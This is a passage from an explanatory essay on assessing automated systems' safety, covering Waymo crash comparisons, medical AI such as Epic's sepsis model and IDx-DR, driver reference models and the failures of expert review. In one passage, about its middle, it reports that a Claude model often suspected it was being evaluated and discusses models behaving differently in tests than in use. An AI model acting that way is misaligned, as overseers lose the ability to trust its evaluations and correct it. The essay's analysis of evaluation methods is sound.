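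Developers have to deal with the remaining uncertainty on public roads, and they limit the danger by starting small. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, gives Waymo's mileage by city. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, they drove 70,000 in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024.

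By the formula, a stage that ends after a million failure-free miles supports a failure rate below three per million miles, so another stage of the same length should produce about three failures at most. If the next stage is ten times as long, the same evidence allows for up to about thirty. Staged release therefore limits the harm from overestimating safety only if each stage is not much larger than the one before. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing for new technologies when society can tolerate some failures, but they would not rely on it where a failure would be irreversible or too serious to allow even once.

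### What Waymo's crashes show

Waymo has now driven far enough for real crashes to replace some of the predictions. The newest peer-reviewed study that the company lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by its own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. It sorts the crashes into eleven types and compares each with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96 per cent below the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). Single-vehicle crashes with injuries were also significantly rarer, and no crash type was significantly more common.

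Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Human drivers covering that distance on the same streets would be expected to have 404 intersection crashes with injuries, and Waymo had 15. The difference is smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against an expected 169), in which a car can avoid hitting others more easily than it can avoid being hit.

Waymo reports a 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, based on about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Because chance has a large effect on such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85 and 99 per cent, assuming the human rate is known exactly, though even the lower end is a large improvement.

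RAND's test for deaths requires a fleet to drive a set distance with no deaths at all. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to that distance, but a count of fatal crashes that ignores fault has to include one from January 2025. A Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, killing a person in one of them and pushing that car into an empty, stationary Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). RAND's benchmark also covers all American roads, including motorways, while Waymo's figures are for surface streets only. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not publish one. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) made the same objection when the total was 96 million miles.

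#### Choosing the human benchmark

A robotaxi's crash rate means little without a decision about which human drivers to compare it with and how to count their crashes. A common mistake is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and collides with somebody else's car has had one crash per 100 miles, so it appears twice as dangerous, although all three vehicles drove equally far before crashing. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both humans and robotaxis. Nationally, this changes the human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

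Reporting also differs. Drivers often don't tell the police about a dented bumper, while federal rules long required robotaxi companies to report any physical contact. Kusano and colleagues therefore focused on crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags, and raised the human injury rate to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous.

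Teoh and colleagues at IIHS collected the federal reports on driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, leaving 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, were not crashes, or occurred while a person was driving. For the remaining 736, they read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so Waymo's total was 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

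The two methods give these rates of injury crashes per million miles:

| Area | Waymo's analysis: Waymo / humans | Reduction | IIHS analysis: Waymo / humans | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 / 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 / 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 / 1.73 | 77% |
| All areas studied | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 / 1.49 | 81% |

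The overall reductions are almost identical, which is reassuring but partly a coincidence, because the analyses cover different years and areas and use different estimates of how dangerous human drivers are. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times the IIHS benchmark. The allowance for unreported crashes explains less than a third of that gap in proportional terms, and the weighting towards busy streets presumably explains much of the rest. Either benchmark supports the conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the exact percentage for any one city is less certain.

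#### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no occupants. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tried to measure the effect across all companies that report to the federal government. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when Jang counted only occupied cars, so empty cars accounted for about two-fifths of the difference. Waymo answers that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82 per cent. This is a good defence of Waymo's overall result, though empty cars may still make its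 injury figures look somewhat better than they otherwise would.

Waymo's cars and human drivers may also use different streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit. They suggest that the cars' more limited operating conditions could explain some of the difference.

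Another complaint is that the average driver is an easy benchmark. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the human figures include people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Waymo uses a stricter standard in some of its simulations, a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. But it cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years. Newer cars are a harder comparison because they have better safety equipment.

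Critics in New York compared Waymo with professional ride-hail drivers and concluded that Waymo is more dangerous. Professional drivers are a sensible benchmark for a taxi service, but according to Miller, a third of the critics' statistical case comes from one San Francisco crash, which involved a speeding Tesla and a stationary Waymo. A result that depends so heavily on that crash is weak evidence.

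I find the source of the data more troubling than any of these.

Researchers have to rely on crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang had a language model classify the crashes from these descriptions, but it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact points to estimate who hit whom. Automated cars struck another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. If automated cars were provoking these collisions by braking abruptly, their rate of being struck should be high. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 40 per cent below the human rate, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

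No comparable rate exists for other companies, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says this leaves no common yardstick for safety claims. Jang's method doesn't need mileage, so it covers every company, but it can show only which kinds of crash are relatively common, not how often a company's cars crash.

### When good results do not transfer

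Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other companies or to cities that Waymo enters later. Medicine has a well-known example of why such warnings matter. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that alerted doctors when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays.

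Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported between 76 and 83 per cent, but the study found 63 per cent. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient who had sepsis.

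A model that recognises a disease equally well in two hospitals can still give a higher share of false alerts in the one where the disease is rarer. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of patients with the disease and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those without it. Its alerts will be correct 69 per cent of the time in a ward where one patient in five has the disease, but only 16 per cent of the time where one in fifty has it. Staff in the second ward may reasonably start to ignore the alerts.

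In a newer case, the crash figures in Waymo's main comparison come from surface streets, because the company has driven relatively few miles on freeways. In 2026 it paused its freeway service and recalled thousands of cars, because some had driven fast through road works, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had not shown how the cars would behave on freeways.

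Some general-purpose AI models pose a different problem because they can recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, made by the American company Anthropic, considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

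When a model suspects it is being tested, the reviewer can no longer assume that it is acting as it would in real use, although it may be, and the suspicion itself is not misbehaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 cases of a test but suspects a test in 480 of them. If its suspicion might have affected its behaviour, only the other 20 cases are straightforward evidence about ordinary use. From 20 trials without a failure, the reviewer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. If all 500 cases counted, the reviewer could conclude that it is below 0.6 per cent.

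In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers had written that code on purpose, so investigators could look for it. A trained model can behave differently in tests without anyone having intended it, and there may be no line of code to find. Reviewers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real tasks, and can compare behaviour in tests with behaviour after release. That comparison requires good monitoring in use, and the Institute's tests indicate that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are also weakening.

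### Change after approval

Both a system and the world around it keep changing after a reviewer approves it. In American medical device law, a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the regulator, the FDA. This rule works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides a plan into three parts.

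- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results it must achieve.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both singly and in combination, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

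A hypothetical program flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and its maker plans to retrain it each year on images from new types of X-ray machine. The protocol requires each new version to find at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs on every type of machine, old and new. The impact assessment identifies the risk that training on new images will make the program worse on old ones. A year later, the retrained version finds 95 per cent on the new machines but 87 per cent on the oldest. The average has improved, but the maker cannot release the update under the plan because it misses the 90 per cent minimum on the oldest machines, and patients at hospitals that use them would be worse off.

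The plan depends on the quality of its test. If the maker tests 20 inadequate retrained versions on the same images, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one will pass is 64 per cent. A reviewer should therefore ask how often the maker may reuse the test images, as well as what the pass mark is.

#### Drift

A change control plan covers changes the maker chooses to make. Performance can also worsen while the software stays the same, which engineers call drift. Sometimes the inputs change, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces darker images. In other cases the inputs look the same but what they predict changes. For example, patients with a certain test result may now usually recover because of a new treatment.

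Staff can spot darker images quickly, since they need only compare this month's images with last year's. A rise in missed diagnoses takes much longer to detect. Suppose the X-ray program normally misses 5 per cent of collapsed lungs and a hospital sees 40 cases a month, so it expects two misses a month. The hospital decides to investigate whenever there are six or more, which would happen by chance in only about one month in 70. If the true miss rate then doubles to 10 per cent, the hospital will reach six misses in only about one month in five. It will therefore take about five months on average to notice the change, assuming someone eventually discovers every miss. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. Several hospitals could detect the drift faster by pooling their cases, provided it affects all of them.

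#### Faults found in service

Monitoring can also uncover faults that were there from the start. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations in the autumn of 2025, several of them after Waymo had updated the software. In December 2025 Waymo announced a recall, which for a fault like this means sending new software to the whole fleet, without bringing the cars into a workshop.

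Crash statistics are a poor way to find this kind of fault. A car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the violation does not appear in the rates that Waymo or IIHS calculated. Cameras on the buses were more likely to catch it. A modest scenario test would not have ruled it out either. If testers had staged 300 encounters with a stopped bus and the car had behaved correctly each time, they could have claimed a failure rate below 1 per cent. At about that rate, a fleet that meets 2,000 stopped buses in a school term could still break the law 20 times.

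The new UN rules legally require manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles in service. In the United States, the federal crash reports are the only national source of such data on driverless cars, and NHTSA designed them mainly to find defects. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, and some were entirely blacked out. They recommend that companies report their miles every month, by location and by whether a person was supervising, and that each crash have a single complete record. Researchers could then calculate every company's crash rate as soon as the data appeared. They would still need other sources, such as the cameras on Austin's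 buses, to detect dangerous driving that has not yet caused a crash.

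## How are risks weighed against benefits?

A reviewer who knows how often a system fails still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. A program that misses one in eight cases of eye disease could be a great help in a town with no eye doctor, but could make care worse in a town with plenty. An acceptance criterion is the rule for making this decision, and it sets how much residual risk is tolerable and for what benefit.

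### What the main criteria permit

Suppose human drivers in a town seriously injure 100 people a year, 70 of them in vehicles and 30 on foot. A company offers to replace every car with an automated one. Its cars would seriously injure 60 people a year, 20 in vehicles and 40 on foot, and everybody accepts these figures.

Engineers say self-driving cars have a positive risk balance if they cause fewer harms overall than human drivers do. The cars easily meet this criterion, but it doesn't account for who gets hurt.

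Railway engineers in France developed a slightly different criterion, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the equivalent system already in use. The existing system need not involve human drivers. If the town already had automated shuttles that would injure only 50 people over the same distance, the new cars would fail. Once a manufacturer's system passes, however, the criterion gives the manufacturer no reason to make it safer, even when it could do so cheaply.

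British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case about a death in a coal mine, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a better night camera would prevent ten of the 40 pedestrian injuries each year for $2 million a year, or $200,000 per injury prevented. If the town values preventing a serious injury at $300,000, the company must fit the camera, although its cars already injure fewer people than human drivers do. It would probably have to fit the camera even at $400,000 per injury, because that cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so. A system can still be very dangerous after its maker has taken every reasonable precaution, so regulators usually add an upper limit on the risk allowed.

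For cars, the usual criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, explains that engineers judge a positive risk balance on the total, and unreasonable risk on each event or hazard. UN Regulation No. 157, on cars that keep their own lane on motorways, combines the two. The text published by UNECE, the UN commission behind the vehicle rules, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The manufacturer must show that its system does not increase risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. If a rule like this applied in the town, the cars would fail it, because they injure more pedestrians than human drivers do.

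Regulation No. 157 is loosely worded about which human drivers an automated car should be compared with. The definition refers to a competent and careful driver, but the two things the manufacturer must show refer only to manually driven vehicles, some of which have drunk drivers. A car could therefore be safer than the average manually driven vehicle and still be more dangerous than one driven carefully.

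For new kinds of medical device, FDA reviewers ask whether the probable benefits to health outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as intended, with adequate warnings. They consider how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain the evidence is, and what alternatives the patient has. They have no fixed level of human performance to compare the device with. The error rate they accept can therefore differ from one use to another.

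### An eye test without an eye doctor

IDx-DR (since renamed LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*) is a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. It gives the clinic a result without any doctor looking at the pictures. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine, partly because of a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The program's maker was one of the institutions behind the trial.

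At ten primary care sites, the trial enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no history of retinopathy. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs for the program after four hours of training. Expert photographers took a more detailed set for a specialist reading centre, whose readings were treated as the correct diagnosis. Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had disease serious enough to need a specialist.

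The program detected 87.2 per cent of these diseased patients (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the other patients (its specificity). Both figures exceeded the targets the researchers had discussed with the FDA beforehand, which were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. However, the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the target.

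Now take 1,000 patients, 200 of them diseased. The program finds about 174 and misses 26. It also refers about 74 patients who don't need a specialist. The alternative is an appointment with a specialist who finds 95 per cent of cases. The comparison makes these assumptions:

- The program works as well as it did in the trial, and all 1,000 patients get a result.
- Patients who skip a specialist appointment are as likely to be diseased as those who attend.
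- Every patient whom the program refers goes on to see a specialist.

| Option | Diseased patients found | Diseased patients not found |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR at the clinic | 174 | 26 |
| Specialist, half the patients attend | 95 | 105 |
| Specialist, 95% attend | 181 | 19 |

The specialist is better only if more than about 92 per cent of patients attend. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, so the middle row is the realistic comparison for most clinics. The 95 per cent detection rate for the specialist is also higher than earlier studies found. Measured against the same standard, ophthalmologists in those studies detected between 33 and 73 per cent of cases. At 73 per cent, a specialist who saw all 1,000 patients would find 146 of those with the disease.

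The last assumption favours the program, because patients it refers must still make the trip to a specialist that many patients skip. If only half go, 87 diseased patients reach a specialist, fewer than the 95 found when half of all patients see one in the first place. People who have just heard that they may have a serious eye disease are probably more likely to go than people who receive a routine reminder, but a clinic would need to check. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* recounts a randomised trial called ACCESS, in which an autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100 per cent. Patients referred after such a screening must still go to a specialist.

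The cases that the program misses also tend to be the less urgent ones. In the trial, it detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight. A patient with a milder case gets another chance at the next screening. But the program looks for only one disease. It did not flag six participants with a possible sign of glaucoma, about two of whom probably had glaucoma. Using the program therefore takes away a check for other diseases only from patients who would otherwise have seen a specialist.

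The results also depended on testing the program in ordinary clinics. An almost identical version had reached 97 per cent sensitivity on laboratory images. Using that figure to weigh benefits against risks would have put the number of missed patients in the example at six instead of 26.

### Turning a careful driver into a number

Regulation No. 157 has to settle whether a human would have avoided a particular crash, which the eye trial did not, and it uses a simulated driver to do so. If a car in the next lane starts to cut in, the simulated driver treats the first 37.5 centimetres of movement from the centre of that lane as normal wandering. Once the other car goes beyond that, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, and another 0.75 seconds pass before its own car starts to slow. Its braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared.

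At 60 kilometres per hour, a car covers 16.7 metres a second. The driver travels 19 metres before braking and 18 metres while braking, 37 metres in all. Because the braking force builds up gradually, the car travels about 5 metres further.

In most cut-ins, the human driver only needs to slow to the other car's speed. If that car is travelling at 40 kilometres per hour, she needs a gap of about 10 metres. A collision is therefore preventable if the car cuts in 12 metres ahead, and the automated car must avoid it. If the gap is only 8 metres, a collision is unpreventable and does not count against the automated car, although the drafters expected automated cars to avoid some of these collisions too.

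The result depends on which driver the regulator simulates. Regulation No. 157 includes a second model, of a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes gently at first. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives that model's reaction time and maximum braking. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) derives a third, faster model from the regulation's rule on cut-ins. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses a driver whose reaction time varies around an average of 0.92 seconds. Assuming full braking with no build-up, these drivers would stop from 60 kilometres per hour as follows.

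| Simulated driver | Delay before braking | Braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation No. 157, first model | 1.15 s | 7.6 | 37 m |
| Regulation No. 157, second model | 0.75 s | 6 | 36 m |
| Model based on the cut-in rule | 0.35 s | 6 | 29 m |
| Average driver in the 2023 study | 0.92 s | 6 | 38 m |

A child standing 33 metres ahead would be safe with only one of these four drivers. The delays are also not strictly comparable, because each model's delay may begin at a different moment. Scanlon and colleagues make this criticism of all models with a fixed reaction time, and add that real reaction times depend on the situation. For example, people respond quickly when a car ahead brakes hard, but take longer when a danger develops slowly (Waymo, 2022).

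Waymo therefore built its own reference driver, the unimpaired and always attentive one in its simulations, from recordings of human crashes and near-crashes. The model responds faster when the surprise is more sudden, and it is more consistently attentive than any real person. Scanlon and colleagues tested it on 16 conflicts from the reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, each started by another road user. The model avoided a collision in ten of them and Waymo's software in twelve. The model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent and the software by 93 per cent.

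A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be luck. The software's lower injury risk in all 16 conflicts is more persuasive, although Waymo designed both the software and the benchmark. The study also covers only the last moments before a crash. The reference driver starts each conflict at the speed and position set by Waymo's software, so the comparison doesn't test whether a careful person would have slowed down earlier and avoided the conflict.

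### The dispute over "competent and careful"

The new UN rules on automated driving cover much more than motorway lanes, and they too require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Guidance on how a manufacturer could show this was being drafted in 2026. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed in May that each manufacturer explain how it applies the phrase, allowing for national differences. The manufacturer could use a reference driver, or a behaviour-based approach that assesses how the car drives. A further proposal for the guidance calls the phrase a general concept and does not presume that any one approach is better.

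The case for behaviour-based methods is that a driver can avoid every collision and still drive badly. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) takes "careful" to mean noticing risks in time and "competent" to mean handling them skilfully. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that virtual tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and neglect other aspects of good driving.

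*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) shows that a driving program can be competent but too cautious. Autoware Universe, an open-source program, passed the test of competence by completing 108 cut-ins without a collision. The researchers scored its caution separately and rated 98 of the runs "ultra-conservative". In 17 low-risk runs, it braked far too hard when very light braking would have been enough. Comparing the program with a reference driver would not expose this fault, because that standard covers only avoiding the collision ahead, not the danger that hard braking might pose to the driver behind.

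An advantage of reference drivers is that outsiders can check the result. Under the proposed guidance, a manufacturer could choose a comparator that its car beats, and the stopping distances above suggest how much latitude it would have. The authority can reject a poor explanation, but it has no figure of its own to cite. The German trade magazine Autohaus, in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, calls the driving skill that the UN rules require modest. Judges in negligence cases manage with a similar imaginary person, the reasonable driver, but they assess one crash after it has happened, whereas a manufacturer has to know the standard while designing the car.

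A workable compromise would let manufacturers choose their methods but also require them all to report results against the same published reference driver. Authorities could then compare cars, and the behaviour-based tests would cover what the reference driver leaves out.

### The case for releasing early

If any of these criteria is set too strictly, people die in crashes that a better-than-human car would have avoided. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, estimates how many. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the report's scenarios. In one, Americans can buy automated cars from 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars improve to about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040,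 and the cars save 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 possible futures that Kalra and Groves examined.

Very little of this gain comes from the cars being 10 per cent safer. Human drivers were involved in about 37,000 deaths in 2016. If automated cars did 5 per cent of the driving and were 10 per cent safer, they would prevent about 185 deaths a year. Nearly all of the 1.1 million depends on the cars later becoming much safer and much more common, and on early release speeding this up. Kalra and Groves argue that wide use makes the cars improve faster because they learn from the miles they drive.

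Waymo's experience supports part of this argument. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and it expanded on public roads long before anyone could show that its cars caused fewer deaths. But it learned from a fairly small fleet that it owned and could update or withdraw, and didn't sell barely better cars to the public. If most of the learning can happen that way, delaying widespread sales leads to fewer avoidable deaths than the RAND scenarios imply.

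The test mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated is too large for anyone to confirm before release that a car's rate of fatal crashes is 10 per cent lower than that of human drivers. A regulator who aims for "slightly better than human" could therefore easily approve a car that is slightly worse, and releasing it early would then increase deaths.

Kalra thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between better than average and nearly perfect. She does not recommend the lowest possible bar, warning that public anger after one crash could halt the industry. RAND discloses that her husband ran a self-driving company, Nuro, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work. The Scottish Law Commission, in a joint report with its counterpart for England and Wales, also did not demand perfection. It declined to recommend that a car always stop clear of traffic when a person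 fails to take over, partly because human drivers can't always do so and partly because the rule might delay the benefits of self-driving for too long.

### Who bears the remaining risk

In RAND's totals, a life saved in a car cancels out a life lost on the pavement. In the imaginary town, that would mean accepting ten more injured pedestrians a year in exchange for 50 fewer injured people in vehicles. A criterion based on the total would not show that pedestrians, who did not choose the cars and may never ride in one, were worse off.

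Refusing the cars would also do harm, because those 50 people would go on being injured. It is better to look for a remedy first. The night camera would bring pedestrian injuries back down to 30, the same as with human drivers, for $2 million a year. Until the company fits it, the town could limit the cars to daylight. The town faces a hard choice between the two groups only if no such remedy exists.

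Waymo has a rule for its simulated tests that is meant to stop good results with trucks, for example, from making up for bad ones with cyclists. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that the software must do at least as well as the reference driver in each group of similar conflicts, and also for vehicles as a whole and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo uses a reference driver who reacts faster. It counts a simulated collision as serious if an adult pedestrian has a 10 per cent chance of serious injury, or a child a 1.5 per cent chance. Waymo's crash record gives no sign that the company achieved its better total by making pedestrians less safe.

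These groups are based on the kind of conflict and the kind of road user. If the software detected wheelchair users or people with dark skin less reliably, the average for pedestrians could still hide the problem.

In the IDx-DR trial, 13 per cent of Black participants who completed the procedures lacked a result that the researchers could fully analyse, compared with 6 per cent of all other participants who completed them. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of these two groups, using the numbers in their table, suggests that chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100 trials. The cause is unclear. The program could not get good enough images in 33 of the 73 incomplete cases, and the reading centre's verdict was missing in the other 40, but the table does not split either group by race.

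Abràmoff and colleagues also found no effect of race on sensitivity. This is reassuring, but the evidence is weak because only about 56 of the 198 diseased participants were Black, assuming disease was equally common in all groups. If the program had detected 90 per cent of cases in other patients and 80 per cent in Black patients, a trial of this size would have had less than a 50 per cent chance of finding the difference. A regulator who wants to protect a particular group therefore has to name it before the trial begins and require enough participants from it to detect a difference.

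## How reliable is expert review?

A regulator can name the right groups to protect and still approve a dangerous system if reviewers check the evidence badly. Reviewers need independence from the developer, access to the system and its records, and competence in both the technology and safety engineering. They also need enough time and some power to say no, such as by withholding approval or at least publishing an unwelcome finding.

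It is hard for a reviewer to have expertise, access and independence all at once. The people who understand a new AI system best usually work for its developer, or recently did. Outsiders get access only if the developer signs an agreement. If the developer also pays for the review, a harsh reviewer may lose the next contract.

### The Nimrod and the 737 MAX

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case with a project team at the defence ministry. Another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser.

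Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case missed the key dangers, although it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left many hazards open or unclassified without making clear to the ministry how many, and that QinetiQ had supported the sign-off without properly reading BAE's reports.

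The project had money, time and an outside adviser. But the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record is weak evidence about rare combinations, such as fuel escaping near a hot pipe, and the safety case was meant to find such combinations.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX, had full legal power to refuse approval. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The software did what its specification required, so verification alone could not have exposed the danger.

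The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid and managed them. The FAA had good reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft and the agency could not easily hire enough people to replace them. But during development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time. The US transport department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change.

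In a 2020 report on the aircraft, the majority staff of the House of Representatives' transport committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding employees who did this delegated work said they perceived undue pressure. Reviewers' objections also have little effect if their managers will not act on them. The committee's staff described a dispute in which the FAA's own specialists thought debris from a failed engine could cut the rudder cables, but FAA managers sided with Boeing.

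### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that engineers who have to show in a safety case that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks the whole effort should instead aim to show that the system is unsafe, as in a hazard analysis, where engineers start from an accident and work out what could cause it.

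The Nimrod case fits her criticism well. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases". *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a summary of his review by the consultancy Risktec, lists his six principles for them, including that they should be succinct, home-grown and "document-lite".

Defenders of safety cases accept that authors are biased and rely on reviewers to correct for it. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, reviewers search for doubts, called defeaters, and can write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough.

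This answers only part of the objection. Reviewers who look for gaps in a developer's argument may still overlook a danger that is missing from it entirely. They also need to work out for themselves how the system could cause harm, preferably before they read the developer's account. With that added, the two sides are fairly close and differ mainly on timing. Engineers who are still designing a system can address a doubt with some redesign, but once customers are waiting for delivery, everyone involved has a reason to explain it away.

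### Six people and one safety case

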